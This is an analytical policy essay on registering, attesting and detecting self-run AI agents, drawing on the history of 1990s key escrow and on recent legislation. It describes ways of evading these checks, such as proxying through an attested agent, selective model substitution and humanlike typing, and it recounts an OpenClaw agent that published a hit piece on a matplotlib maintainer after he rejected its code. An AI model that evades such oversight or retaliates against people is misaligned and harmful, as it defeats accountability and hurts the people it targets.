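With remote attestation, hardware produces the report about the software, so the user can't simply rewrite it. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip and certifies the matching public key. As the device loads software, the chip computes a hash of each program. It then signs the hashes together with a random number from the relying party, so the user can't reuse an old report. The relying party checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

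This can work with open-source software. Anyone can inspect the published code and, if the project builds its releases in a repeatable way, confirm its hash. The home user could then prove they were running an official version of OpenClaw. But if they changed one line, the hash would no longer match, and the shop could not tell a harmless correction from a disabled safeguard. The user would have to choose between editing the agent and getting it approved, unless someone was willing to assess their version.

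Zhou adds that an approved program can still pick up new tools while running, so attestation doesn't remove the need to check its abilities. The home user could also run an attested agent that only forwards messages from an uncertified one. This resembles encrypting a message before sending it through Clipper, because the mark would be genuine but wouldn't show where the message came from.

Attestation also has to withstand owners who physically tamper with their machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, recovered signing keys from fully updated Intel hardware, and used them to forge attestation reports. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. That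 is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own buildings, but a home user has physical access to the machine.

Few home users would attempt such an attack to make an ordinary purchase, but a criminal might, and could then sell forged reports until the manufacturer revoked the stolen key. Most home computers lack the server features that TEE.fail attacked. They usually have a simpler security chip that can sign a record of how the computer started, but that record normally does not cover an agent the user launches later. A home user could instead rent a cloud server with full attestation, but the cloud company could then shut the agent down.

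A checker can also test which model an agent uses by rerunning its past requests and comparing the new answers with the recorded ones, since a language model with the same settings gives nearly the same answer to the same input. Suppose a user secretly substitutes another model on 3% of tasks, and the checker notices every substitution it tests. The chance that 100 randomly chosen checks include no substituted task is 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5%. In general, if an agent passes *n* checks, then by Zhou's formula the undetected share is at most 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is the accepted risk of being fooled. At a 5% risk, passing ten checks only rules out substitution on more than about 26% of tasks.

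Open weights make this method easier, because the checker can download the same model. But models vary in how consistently they repeat themselves, and Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference across 15,120 comparisons of nine models from seven providers. The checker also needs the original requests, which for a home user could include private letters and bank statements. And the user could run the declared model only for the tasks they record and use another for the rest.

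### Watermarks in open-weight models

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the text a model writes. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the software slightly favours one half. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 favoured words. If a text of that length contained 140, someone with the key could be almost certain that it had the watermark, because fewer than one in a million texts would contain that many by chance.

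The user can't turn this step off when a company hosts the model, but with an open-weight model the step is part of the software on the user's computer, and the user can delete it. Developers have therefore tried to train the weights to produce the pattern. In 2025 Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the existing methods and found that the watermarks did not reliably survive common changes to open-weight models, such as further training, merging two models, or compressing the weights to fit a smaller computer. Many people make these changes for ordinary reasons, so a watermark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

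Even a durable watermark would identify only the model, not the operator responsible, because everyone who downloaded the model would get the same pattern. Detecting the watermark also requires a fairly long text, and an agent that clicks through a shop's pages and types an address produces almost no text to test.

### Which objections apply to an agent register

Clipper gave a third party the means to read private messages, while an identity mark only has to show who is responsible for an agent. Abelson and colleagues drew this distinction in 1997, when several government proposals linked the two functions. A body that certifies users' public keys never learns their private keys. A thief who stole the certifier's own private key could issue false certificates but couldn't read anyone's messages.

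A register also doesn't need spare copies of the keys that agents sign with. If the home user loses a key, the register can cancel it and list a new one. Froomkin adds that a spare copy would do harm, because signers could then deny their own signatures by blaming whoever held the copy. A register that stores only names and public keys therefore avoids the strongest objection to escrow, that one theft could expose everyone's secrets.

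Such a register would still be worth stealing because it would contain personal records connecting agents to their operators. The Office of Personnel Management also lost personal records, not encryption keys. A theft would be more dangerous if the register also recorded every check, since those records would show which shops, clinics and political groups each person's agent had visited. The register can avoid collecting this history by letting relying parties verify credentials themselves. Kroehl notes that anyone with the issuer's public key can do so without contacting a central service, although a single organisation still runs MolTrust's registry. Relying parties would still have to check for revoked credentials, but they could download the whole revocation list instead of asking about one agent.

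The pseudonymous register that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe is closer to escrow, because it keeps names secret but allows their release through due legal process. A corrupt employee could sell a name, or an official could obtain one with a false court order. These risks are easier to manage than they were with Clipper. An investigator who wants to know whose agent defrauded a seller last week can usually wait a few days, so the register could keep names offline or split them between two bodies. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues thought these precautions impractical for encryption keys because the police wanted access so quickly. The register could also tell operators when it had released their names, unless a judge ordered a delay.

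The law could also provide an equivalent of forward secrecy by setting a date for deleting the register's link between an agent and its operator. A telephone can delete its session key when a call ends, but the register must keep this link for as long as a victim might sue. Without a deletion date, a government elected in twenty years could trace an anonymous comment that an agent posted today.

The complexity objection depends on what the register covers. Listing people and their public keys is a familiar task, and the web's certificate system already does something similar for a huge number of websites. Listing every agent, including copies that exist for 20 milliseconds, would bring back the problem of numbers that the 1997 report described. Certifying the software after every edit would be even harder. A register of operators avoids most of this work and leaves people free to change their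 software.

Jurisdiction remains as difficult as it was in 2015. If a Chinese court ordered a European register to name the operator of an agent that had criticised the Chinese government, the register would need grounds to refuse. If it refused every foreign request, a seller defrauded from abroad might never learn whom to sue. No technical design can settle which offences justify releasing a name, so governments would have to agree on them.

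## Whether voluntary certification stays voluntary

A simple register of operators stays simple only if nobody later adds conditions for listing. In the 1990s, after the Clipper chip failed to sell, the American and British governments each tried to attach key escrow to the certificates people would need to do business online. Both called their plans voluntary. People who run their own agents at home are in a similar position today. No law forbids an uncertified agent, but shops, payment networks and companies that filter web traffic can refuse it, which could exclude self-run agents without a ban.

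### Escrow as the price of a certificate

In May 1996 the White House circulated a draft plan, *Enabling Privacy, Commerce, Security and Public Safety in the Global Information Infrastructure* (McConnell and Appel, 1996), for a "key management infrastructure", a network of certificate authorities that confirm who owns a public key. McConnell and Appel promised that participation would be voluntary. But users would need a certificate to take part, and to get one they would have to give an approved escrow body enough information to unlock their data.

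People could stay out of the certificate network, but strangers would then have no official way to check their keys. Froomkin called escrow "the price of admission" and warned that the plan might exclude anyone who refused from electronic commerce. No other American proposal for a certificate network at the time required users to hand over their private keys.

A footnote exempted keys used for signing, since anyone with a copy of such a key could forge its owner's signature. Froomkin pointed out that this exemption could not work with RSA, the most common system, because an RSA key can both sign and encrypt. If the government demanded copies of RSA keys, people could no longer be sure who had signed a document, but if it exempted them, people could use the exempt keys to encrypt.

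The policy Vice President Gore announced that October relied on export rules instead. A 1997 draft bill, which opponents attributed to the administration, again linked certificates to escrow. *Full Text Draft Legislation* (1997) declared participation "voluntary" just before a title on registering certificate authorities.

### The Secure Public Networks Act

In June 1997, U.S. Senators John McCain, Bob Kerrey and Ernest Hollings introduced a similar bill, the *Secure Public Networks Act*. It declared private participation voluntary and barred any government from requiring escrow for keys used only for private communications. But under section 405, a registered certificate authority could certify a key that "can be used for encryption" only if the key's owner had stored recovery information with a registered agent or made another approved arrangement.

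The bill had the problem Froomkin described. Its exemption for signatures covered information used "solely" for purposes such as proving identity. An RSA key used only for signing would have met that description, but it would still have fallen under section 405 because it could also be used for encryption.

Nothing in the bill stopped an unregistered authority from issuing certificates without escrow, but several provisions would have put it at a disadvantage:

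- Registered authorities that followed the rules had a complete defence against most damages claims outside contract.
- Courts would treat a customer's choice of a registered authority as evidence of reasonable care.
- Encrypted networks built with federal money had to use key recovery, as did encryption products that the government bought for its own secure networks.

A bank's lawyers would have had good reason to insist on a registered authority, and customers would then have needed escrowed keys to do business with the bank. Safdar (1997), in *Senate to vote on mandatory key escrow*, which urged people to telephone their senators, said the bill would make key recovery a condition of taking part in electronic commerce. That overstates the bill's text but is a fair prediction of the effect of its incentives. The Clinton Administration (1997), writing to McCain about the bill, called key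 recovery a "market-driven" approach.

The President could also have weakened the bill's promise that participation would be voluntary. Section 901 let the President waive any provision of the bill in the interests of national security or "domestic safety and security", and required a report to Congress within 15 days. A waiver could have lifted the ban on compulsory escrow, but the President would still have needed another legal power to impose escrow.

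*Encryption Technology* (Nunno, 1998), a briefing for Congress, says that the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 19 June without a hearing but never filed the report that normally precedes a floor vote. ProPublica's *Secure Public Networks Act* lists a Judiciary Committee hearing on 9 July as the last major action. At that hearing Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, complained that the bill still allowed strong encryption without key recovery. The computer industry and privacy groups objected to the government's pressure for key recovery, so the compromise had few committed supporters.

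By September Freeh wanted a law requiring manufacturers to build key recovery into their products. That month the House Intelligence Committee voted to require access features in all encryption products sold after January 2000. Two weeks later the House Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment by 35 votes to 16. It also voted to ban making authentication certificates depend on escrow. Congress enacted none of these measures, but a House committee had voted for mandatory access within three months of a Senate committee's vote for a "voluntary" system.

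### Britain's licensing plan

In March 1997 the British government proposed to license "trusted third parties", companies that would certify cryptographic keys, store them or provide related services. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Licensing of Trusted Third Parties for the Provision of Encryption Services* (1997) emphasised that nobody would have to use these companies. But anyone who offered such services to the British public would need a licence, even if they charged nothing or only certified keys.

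To get a licence, a provider had to show that it could meet the government's conditions for legal access to keys. The government did not want access to keys used only for signatures. It also asked whether courts should presume that a signature certified by a licensed provider was genuine, which would have made anyone disputing the signature prove it was false. A user could have stayed outside the system, but would have had few lawful providers to choose from and a signature that was harder to defend in court.

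The plan drew 260 responses. In its summary, the UK Government reported that the most common general criticism was the plan's failure to separate licensing from police access. Most respondents approved of licensing in principle, mainly as a way to protect consumers. The most frequent objection to the access proposals was that criminals would bypass them and law-abiding users would bear the cost.

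The Labour government elected in May 1997 accepted part of this criticism. In the Department of Trade and Industry's *Secure Electronic Commerce Statement* (1998), it made licensing voluntary for providers as well and treated electronic signatures separately from encryption. Providers that chose to be licensed for encryption services would still have to make keys recoverable. The government also intended licensed authorities to issue certificates reliable enough for an electronic signature to count as equivalent to a handwritten one.

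Prime Minister Tony Blair gave up the link to escrow in March 1999, telling technology executives that "key escrow is not the answer", according to *Press Releases* (1999) from FIPR, a British research group on internet policy. In its paper on the draft bill that summer, the UK Government dropped the presumption in favour of licensed signatures and said courts would admit every type of electronic signature.

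A committee of MPs suspected that access had been the main purpose. Telepolis' *Spy agencies' "key escrow" plan is dead, buried and reviled* quotes the committee's verdict that without escrow, the rationale for the bill was "open to question". The UK Parliament passed a bill anyway, but Section 14 of the resulting *Electronic Communications Act 2000* bars ministers from using the conditions of an approval to make anyone deposit a key. Ministers never brought the approval scheme into force, and the Act's amended text records the scheme's automatic repeal in May 2005. Electronic commerce grew without it, using certificates that required no escrow.

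### Signed requests on the web

Private companies now control most of the checks that an agent might have to pass. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules, is still developing Web Bot Auth, the signing method that EFF criticises. An agent's operator publishes a public key at a fixed address on a web domain. The agent then adds three lines to each request: the key's location, what the signature covers and when it expires, and the signature itself.

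The home user could do all of this without anyone's permission for the price of a domain name, about $10 a year. But each website's operator still decides whether to admit an agent from an unknown domain, and many operators leave that decision to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites.

Cloudflare began to recognise signed agents in 2025. An operator applies through a Cloudflare account, and the company decides whether to add the agent to its list. That year, Cloudflare asked for more than 1,000 requests a day across several sites, so that it could find the agent in samples of its traffic. A company with thousands of customers can easily meet that threshold, but a household agent that makes an occasional purchase and reads a few articles would struggle to. Website owners can still admit an agent that isn't on the list, though few will consider one household's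 agent individually.

A software project could enrol on behalf of its users, as Block did with Goose, but it can't put a shared private key in the published code because anyone could copy it. The OpenClaw Foundation could instead run a service that signs requests for users' agents. It could then withdraw an agent's recognised signature but not shut down the agent, and it would be responsible for the actions of people it cannot supervise.

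Other companies have their own lists and formats. Otsuka and colleagues found that vendors' identity products use incompatible credentials and rely on different authorities. They also note the risk of a "two-tiered web" in the OpenID Foundation's work on agents. Few home users would bother to enrol in five schemes, whereas a company can pay staff to do it.

### Payment networks

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth, in October 2025. Shops using the protocol check an agent's signature against keys that Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents substitute card numbers with limits on their use. Anyone can read Visa's technical specification, but both networks designed enrolment for businesses that build or host agents. A home user could write software that follows Visa's protocol and still not have an approved key.

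The home user's agent can still pay with an ordinary card number, but that could change without a formal ban on self-run agents. When a shop uses the card networks' existing online identity check, the cardholder's bank usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment instead of the shop. If the networks gave shops the same protection only for registered agents, shops would have a financial reason to refuse others. The Secure Public Networks Act used the same kind of incentive when it shielded registered authorities from lawsuits.

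Some newer protocols suit self-run agents better. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes x401, which lets a website request evidence of who authorised an agent's action. It isn't tied to one credential issuer, and it checks the person's authority rather than the software's maker. A home user with an accepted proof of identity could therefore use it with an agent they had modified themselves. But each website would still choose which issuers to trust, and at launch the only live service that could answer such a request came from Proof, the company that developed x401.

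Another protocol, x402, lets software pay a website directly, typically in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, without a card or an account. A self-run agent could use it to buy a news article or some data. It is less useful for buying a kettle, because the shop also needs a delivery address and the buyer may want a refund.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon said that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity released a workaround for a technical block within a day. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should have the customer's rights. It also suspected that Amazon wanted shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements.

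In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that the agent entered with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

The judge's distinction matters for home users because Comet, like OpenClaw, works in a browser on the customer's own computer. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court had already held that a company broke computer-access law when it kept using Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had consented. A court could apply the same reasoning to a home user who had received such a warning. Amazon would more likely close the user's account, which requires no lawsuit.

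The dispute also shows why identifying itself honestly can hurt a self-run agent. Amazon can block Comet if it identifies itself and accuse it of deception if it doesn't. An identity mark helps the home user only if some shops will admit agents that carry it. Senator Warner's bill would require large platforms to admit outside agents that consumers choose, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026) explains.

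### Secure Boot and the owner's own keys

Open software has survived one major certification scheme on personal computers. Secure Boot makes a computer check the signature on its startup software before running it, which blocks some kinds of malware. Most PCs come with Microsoft's keys installed. When Microsoft required Secure Boot for Windows 8 certification in 2012, Linux developers feared that new PCs would be unable to start Linux.

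Microsoft's rules for ordinary PCs required manufacturers to let owners switch Secure Boot off or install their own keys. On Windows devices with ARM chips, mostly tablets, the rules prohibited switching it off. Microsoft thus ran an open scheme and a closed one at the same time, with much the same technology. Owners could still easily install Linux on PCs but effectively could not on those tablets.

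Microsoft also agreed to sign a small program called shim, which starts first and then checks the rest of the system against keys chosen by the Linux project or the computer's owner. Fedora, a large Linux project, paid a one-off $99 fee for access to the signing service. The main Linux versions now start on most PCs without changes to the settings. Smaller projects must have their own copy of shim reviewed and then wait for Microsoft to sign it, and some tell users to turn Secure Boot off instead. Independent developers therefore kept their users, but the easiest way to get their systems to start on most PCs still depends on a competitor's signature.

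The owner's right has weakened since then. Starting with Windows 10 in 2015, Microsoft let manufacturers decide whether to include the off switch. In 2025 some online games, including *Battlefield 6*, began requiring Secure Boot to deter cheating, so owners who turned it off couldn't play them.

The comparison with agents is limited because a home user who installs their own key on their own PC is deciding only what that PC will trust. They can't install a key on a shop's server, so the shop has to agree to accept the user's key.

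### Android's developer checks

Google's plan for Android is closer to a register of agents. In August 2025 it announced that certified Android devices would stop installing apps from unverified developers, including apps from outside Google's store. Developers would have to give their legal name, address and contact details, and register each app and its signing key. Some would also have to upload official identification. The standard fee was $25. Google said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the open internet than in its own store.

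F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, said Google's registration rule would end the project as it existed. F-Droid doesn't require its contributors to register with Google. It also builds many apps from source code and signs them itself, so it would have to register those apps' identifiers in its own name, in effect taking them from the people who wrote the apps. Google would have checked only who had registered an app, not whether it was safe. F-Droid argued that its own method, which lets anyone inspect the code, protects users better.

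Google made two concessions that November and gave details in March 2026. Students and hobbyists could share apps with up to 20 devices through a free account that didn't require official identification. Experienced users could install unverified apps after turning on a developer setting, restarting the phone, waiting a day and confirming their choice. F-Droid and its allies still objected, because a person who wants one app may give up during the wait and Google can change the procedure later.

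Google scheduled the rule to take effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 and in other countries from 2027, so it is too early to count any developers it drives away. The concessions would let hobbyists keep writing apps for friends, but they do less for someone who wants to give an app to thousands of strangers without registering.

### Rules that would keep access open

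These cases suggest that for self-run agents to remain usable, a scheme must let home users create their own keys and keep using them after they edit the agent. Secure Boot on PCs allowed something similar, and Web Bot Auth already does. The scheme should also let the user link a key to an existing proof of identity without asking anyone to approve the software.

Registration should be free for an individual with one agent. Cloudflare's traffic threshold would also exclude many home users, even those willing to pay $25. Google's limit of 20 devices is a better model because it exempts small users from requirements written for large ones. Such a limit would need some protection against a fraudster who opens a thousand small accounts, perhaps by allowing one free registration per verified person.

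Having several certifiers would protect users from one company's mistakes or commercial interests only if the certifiers can set different terms. Britain's 1997 plan let users choose among licensed providers, but every provider had to meet the same conditions for access to keys. According to Biometric Update, China has announced a unified identity framework for all AI agents. A home user excluded from such a framework would have nowhere else to apply.

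A refused applicant also needs to be told why and to be able to appeal to someone other than the certifier. Of those who responded to the British plan, 47% supported an independent appeals body and 14% opposed one. A home user can't spend months challenging Cloudflare or Visa over a small purchase, so the appeal would have to be quick and cheap, and the reviewer would need the power to order the applicant's admission.

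The most important protection is a limit on what anyone may demand. Section 14 of the British act is a good model because it prohibited the specific condition that people feared. A law on agents could forbid certifiers and large platforms from requiring remote shutdown, a copy of the user's private key or proof of unaltered software for low-risk actions. Reading a public page or comparing prices should require no identification. For a $42 kettle, the shop needs to know that the cardholder approved the purchase and the spending limit. A business could reasonably ask for more before an agent borrowed money or ordered dangerous chemicals.

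Such a law would limit shops' freedom to choose whom they serve, and a small shop overwhelmed by automated requests has a fair reason to object. The case for applying it to a payment network, or to a company that filters traffic for millions of sites, is much stronger because a home user can't easily avoid them.

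## What can be enforced against self-run agents

Some people would run unregistered agents even if registration were free and took a minute. A government could act against such an agent only by taking the operator to court or working through an intermediary, such as a model host, cloud firm, payment network or platform. Most of these intermediaries see very little of what the agent does.

### Sites that host models and code

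A model host such as Hugging Face can record which file somebody downloaded, when, and from which internet address. If the developer requires people to log in and accept terms, the host also has an account name. It doesn't know whether that person then used the file to run an agent or never opened it. The host can delete a model or restrict who downloads it, but people can get the same file from a host in another country or from a friend, and they can upload an altered version under a new name. Deleting a popular model also takes it away from researchers and companies that use it for other things.

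Code hosts see about as much of the agent software. GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code in August 2022, after the Treasury sanctioned the service. Matthew Green, a cryptography professor who used the code in teaching, soon posted a copy on GitHub. The site restored the original the next month, after the Treasury explained that the sanctions did not forbid publishing the code. If GitHub removed OpenClaw, existing copies would keep running without security fixes, making them easier for attackers to take over.

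### Suppliers of computing power and internet access

A cloud company knows its customers' payment details, can measure how much computing they use, and can switch off their servers in minutes. A company that rents out a model sees more, because it receives the text of each task. Neither can monitor the agent if its operator moves it to a home computer.

Chipmakers normally learn nothing about what a buyer does with a graphics card. Nvidia tried to restrict one use in 2021 by roughly halving the speed at which some new gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more of them would go to gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one card, and by 2022 miners could get software that removed it from most of the others. A limit on agents would be harder to design, because a card does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model running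 on it is buying a kettle or translating a letter.

An internet provider can see which sites a household connects to and how much data passes, but encryption hides the pages. When the model runs at home, the agent's visit to an online shop looks to the provider like any other visit from that address. The provider could cut off the connection, but then everyone in the house would lose internet access.

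The provider's records are more useful after something has gone wrong, because they link an internet address to a subscriber. New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act would let news publishers subpoena such records before suing. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, expect subpoenas to reach VPN and proxy companies too, which route customers' traffic through other addresses. A VPN company that keeps no logs would have nothing to hand over, and a subscriber's name doesn't prove who in the household ran the agent.

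### Platforms, payment networks and courts

The platform where an agent acts is best placed to observe it. A shop sees the account, the clicks and the order, and GitHub sees each message and proposed change. Either can slow the agent down, ask for further proof or close the account. The operator can respond by opening another account or making the agent behave more like a person.

A payment network receives the card details, the seller's name and the amount, but usually not what the customer bought or whether a person placed the order. Banks can ask the cardholder to approve a payment, and in the European Union they generally have to for online payments above €30, with exceptions for payments they judge low-risk. A home user in Dublin whose agent orders a €42 kettle may therefore have to confirm the payment in a banking app. That check makes a person responsible for the purchase even if nobody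 detects the agent.

Operators can avoid card checks with gift cards or cryptocurrency, and an agent that harasses somebody may not need to pay for anything. Payment networks can also badly damage lawful activity. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, although no court had convicted it of a crime.

A court can act only after somebody brings a case. It can then award damages, order the operator to stop and require companies to produce records. These orders achieve little if the operator is anonymous, abroad or has no money.

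| Point of control | What it can see | What it can refuse | How people avoid it | Whom else it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | Downloads, sometimes an account | The file | Other hosts, saved copies | Researchers and other users of the model |
| Code host | Downloads, contributors' accounts | The code and its updates | Copies elsewhere | Companies that build on the code, users who need security fixes |
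| Cloud or model company | Customer details, computing use; for a rented model, the tasks | The account | Own hardware, several suppliers | Small firms that rent computing |
| Chip supplier | The sale | The sale, or in theory some uses | Second-hand cards, altered drivers | Gamers and researchers |
| Internet provider | Sites contacted, subscriber's name | The connection | A VPN or another connection | The rest of the household |
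| Platform | Account, clicks, orders, messages | An action or the account | New accounts, human-like behaviour | People it mistakes for agents |
| Payment network | Card, seller, amount | The payment | Gift cards, cryptocurrency | Lawful sellers and donors |
| Court | Records it orders companies to produce | Further harmful conduct | Anonymity, distance, lack of money | People whom the records wrongly implicate |

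### Telling agents from people

A platform can apply special rules to undeclared agents only if it can recognise them. Websites have long looked for bots by checking internet addresses and the user-agent string, a line in each web request that names the browser or program. Neither check detects the home user's agent, because it uses an ordinary browser on a home connection.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, May 2026) tested what else might identify an agent. The researchers built a website with tasks for booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Seven agents did the tasks, with 1,000 trials per agent. Five came from companies, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, and two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source. The researchers also had 56 students do each task three times on their own computers. The site recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser, such as screen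 size and fonts, and 50 features of behaviour, such as the time between keystrokes. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

The classifier had to tell the agents from one another as well as from people. Its score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone, and a perfect 1 with both. In a separate comparison, it detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

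The agents' behaviour was easy to recognise. Browser Use left about 5 milliseconds between keystrokes on average, and Manus, another company's agent, about 1.4. ChatGPT Agent pasted whole passages, sometimes with the Windows shortcut even though its browser reported running on a Mac. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (June 2026), a study that includes agents set up for stealth, cites earlier research showing that inconsistencies like the mismatched shortcut often expose bots with disguised browsers.

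The perfect score is based on only about 109 human sessions, because the test included only some of the 546 that the students produced. By the formula Zhou uses for checks on models, a detector that makes no mistakes in 109 tries could still wrongly flag up to 2.7% of people, with 95% confidence. The true uncertainty is greater because the same students appear several times. The students were also all undergraduates at one university, and somebody who dictates text, uses a screen reader or lets a password manager fill in forms might look more like an agent than they did.

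Operators can also change how their agents behave. Claude normally filled in text boxes directly, but it switched to individual keystrokes when the forum task's instructions required typing. Browser Use's typing speed is a setting in code that anyone can edit. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may act more like people. A home user's agent can share its owner's browser, so its browser features would match the owner's exactly.

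### Why a good detector still flags many people

When most visitors are people, even a low false-alarm rate affects many of them. Suppose a shop receives 1,000,000 visits, of which 2%, or 20,000, come from undeclared agents. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It therefore flags 19,000 agents and 9,800 people, so about a third of the flagged visitors are human, and it misses 1,000 agents. If the false-alarm rate were 2.7%, the highest rate consistent with the *FP-Agent* test, the shop would flag about 26,500 people, which is more than the number of agents it caught.

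Asking each of these visitors to confirm the order by text message would delay 9,800 people by a few seconds, while closing their accounts would lose the shop thousands of genuine customers. Detection is therefore accurate enough to trigger a further check but not to justify a penalty by itself. A regulator who fined operators based on detection alone would be wrong about a third of the time.

Shops would need to do less of this if agents identified themselves, but few of the 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) were documented as doing so at the end of 2025. The index found no documentation that 21 of them disclosed by default that they were AI. Only seven published stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a website could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six explicitly presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers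 on home or local connections. The index relied on public documents and replies from companies and did not test the agents, so some may have identified themselves without their documentation mentioning it.

OpenClaw was not among the 30 agents, most of which are closed commercial products, so self-run agents are not the only ones that fail to identify themselves. A regulator could begin with companies, because it already knows where to find them.

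But that would make the remaining agents harder to police. Suppose three-quarters of the 20,000 agents in the example began to identify themselves. The detector would then flag 4,750 undeclared agents and still flag 9,800 people, so two-thirds of flagged visitors would be human. As more agents comply, people make up a larger share of those flagged, and a shop needs a more accurate detector to keep using the same rule.

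### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word post attacking him by name.

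Nobody knew who ran the AI agent that published an attack on Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that such attacks could now happen with "zero traceability". A follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout*, reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and posted the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that it was acting on its own at the time.

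The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post about this, including the operator's explanation that the project was a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on a sealed-off virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

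Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The 75% includes the possibility that the operator had given the agent a combative personality. Its personality file contained the line "Don't stand down", though the operator did not know when that line had appeared.

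A label saying "this is an AI" would have changed little for Shambaugh, who already knew the agent was one, but it might have helped other readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

A register could have done more, because the agent posted its code, comments and blog through GitHub, and that one platform could have required a registered identifier. Shambaugh could then have asked for the operator's name through a legal process, and the registry could have warned the operator that day. An operator whose name was on file might also have read the agent's posts more carefully. But none of this would have stopped the attack, which appeared within hours of the rejection.

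The claim of "zero traceability" is also overstated. GitHub had records of the account, and the companies that supplied the models probably had payment details. A court could have demanded both. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. If the operator had used only a model running at home, an investigator would have had fewer records to work with, and Shambaugh points out that AI companies' safety filters would not have applied.

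Shambaugh wants rules on AI identification, operator liability and traceable ownership that platforms would have to enforce, and argues that it matters little to the public whether a person ordered the attack. But it matters a good deal for a register, because an inattentive experimenter would probably have registered, while a deliberate harasser could have borrowed or bought somebody else's identity.

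### Bills against disguised bots

Legislators can also prohibit particular conduct while leaving people free to run whatever agents they like. The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, takes this approach. According to the House record, Laurel Lee introduced it on 23 July with two co-sponsors, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The Office of Rep. Bilirakis lists the bill's supporters in *Bilirakis, Lee and Foushee Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*. Most are news publishers, and Reddit is also listed.

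The bill defines a bot as software that accesses a website, and names AI agents as an example. A "stealth bot" is one that doesn't first disclose its identity and purpose, including what it will do with the page's content. The bill prohibits using a stealth bot in a way that is "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation. It also prohibits intentionally disguising a bot as a human user "in connection with a generative AI model or service", even if doing so causes no harm.

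The home user's agent sends an ordinary browser's user-agent string without mentioning OpenClaw, so it is arguably a stealth bot. Buying one kettle hardly burdens a shop, though the shop might argue that the agent harms its commercial operation by ignoring its advertisements. Under the second prohibition, the case would depend on intent. A home user who leaves the browser's settings unchanged hasn't obviously set out to deceive anyone, but one who adjusts the agent's typing speed so that it passes for a person probably has.

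The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 for each violation, and state attorneys general could sue for damages. The bill's drafting is inconsistent, because it lets states sue over breaches of regulations that it gives nobody, including the commission, the power to write. As a result, nobody would have clear power to decide how an agent should state its purpose.

The bill requires a bot to disclose its own identity, apparently not its operator's, and creates no register or certificate. A home user could comply by changing a line of text, so the bill is much easier to reconcile with self-run agents than a licensing rule would be. But unlike Senator Warner's bill, it gives agents that disclose their identity truthfully no right of access, so a shop could use the disclosure to block them.

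New York's counterpart bill still awaited the governor's signature in mid-October. It protects news sites with at least 1,000 monthly users in the state and applies to individuals as well as businesses. Its definition of a crawler includes AI agents. As Martinez and colleagues read it, a crawler's user-agent string must give the software's name and version and the company behind it. A home user has no company to name, and the string may be too short for everything the bill requires.

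Like the first federal prohibition, New York's applies only if the crawler burdens or economically harms the site. Only the state's attorney general could sue, for up to $15,000 a day per violation, though it is unclear whether each visit would count as a separate violation. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects in its *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026) that the bill does not require offenders to have known what they were doing. This matters for home users because many have never looked at their agent's user-agent string.

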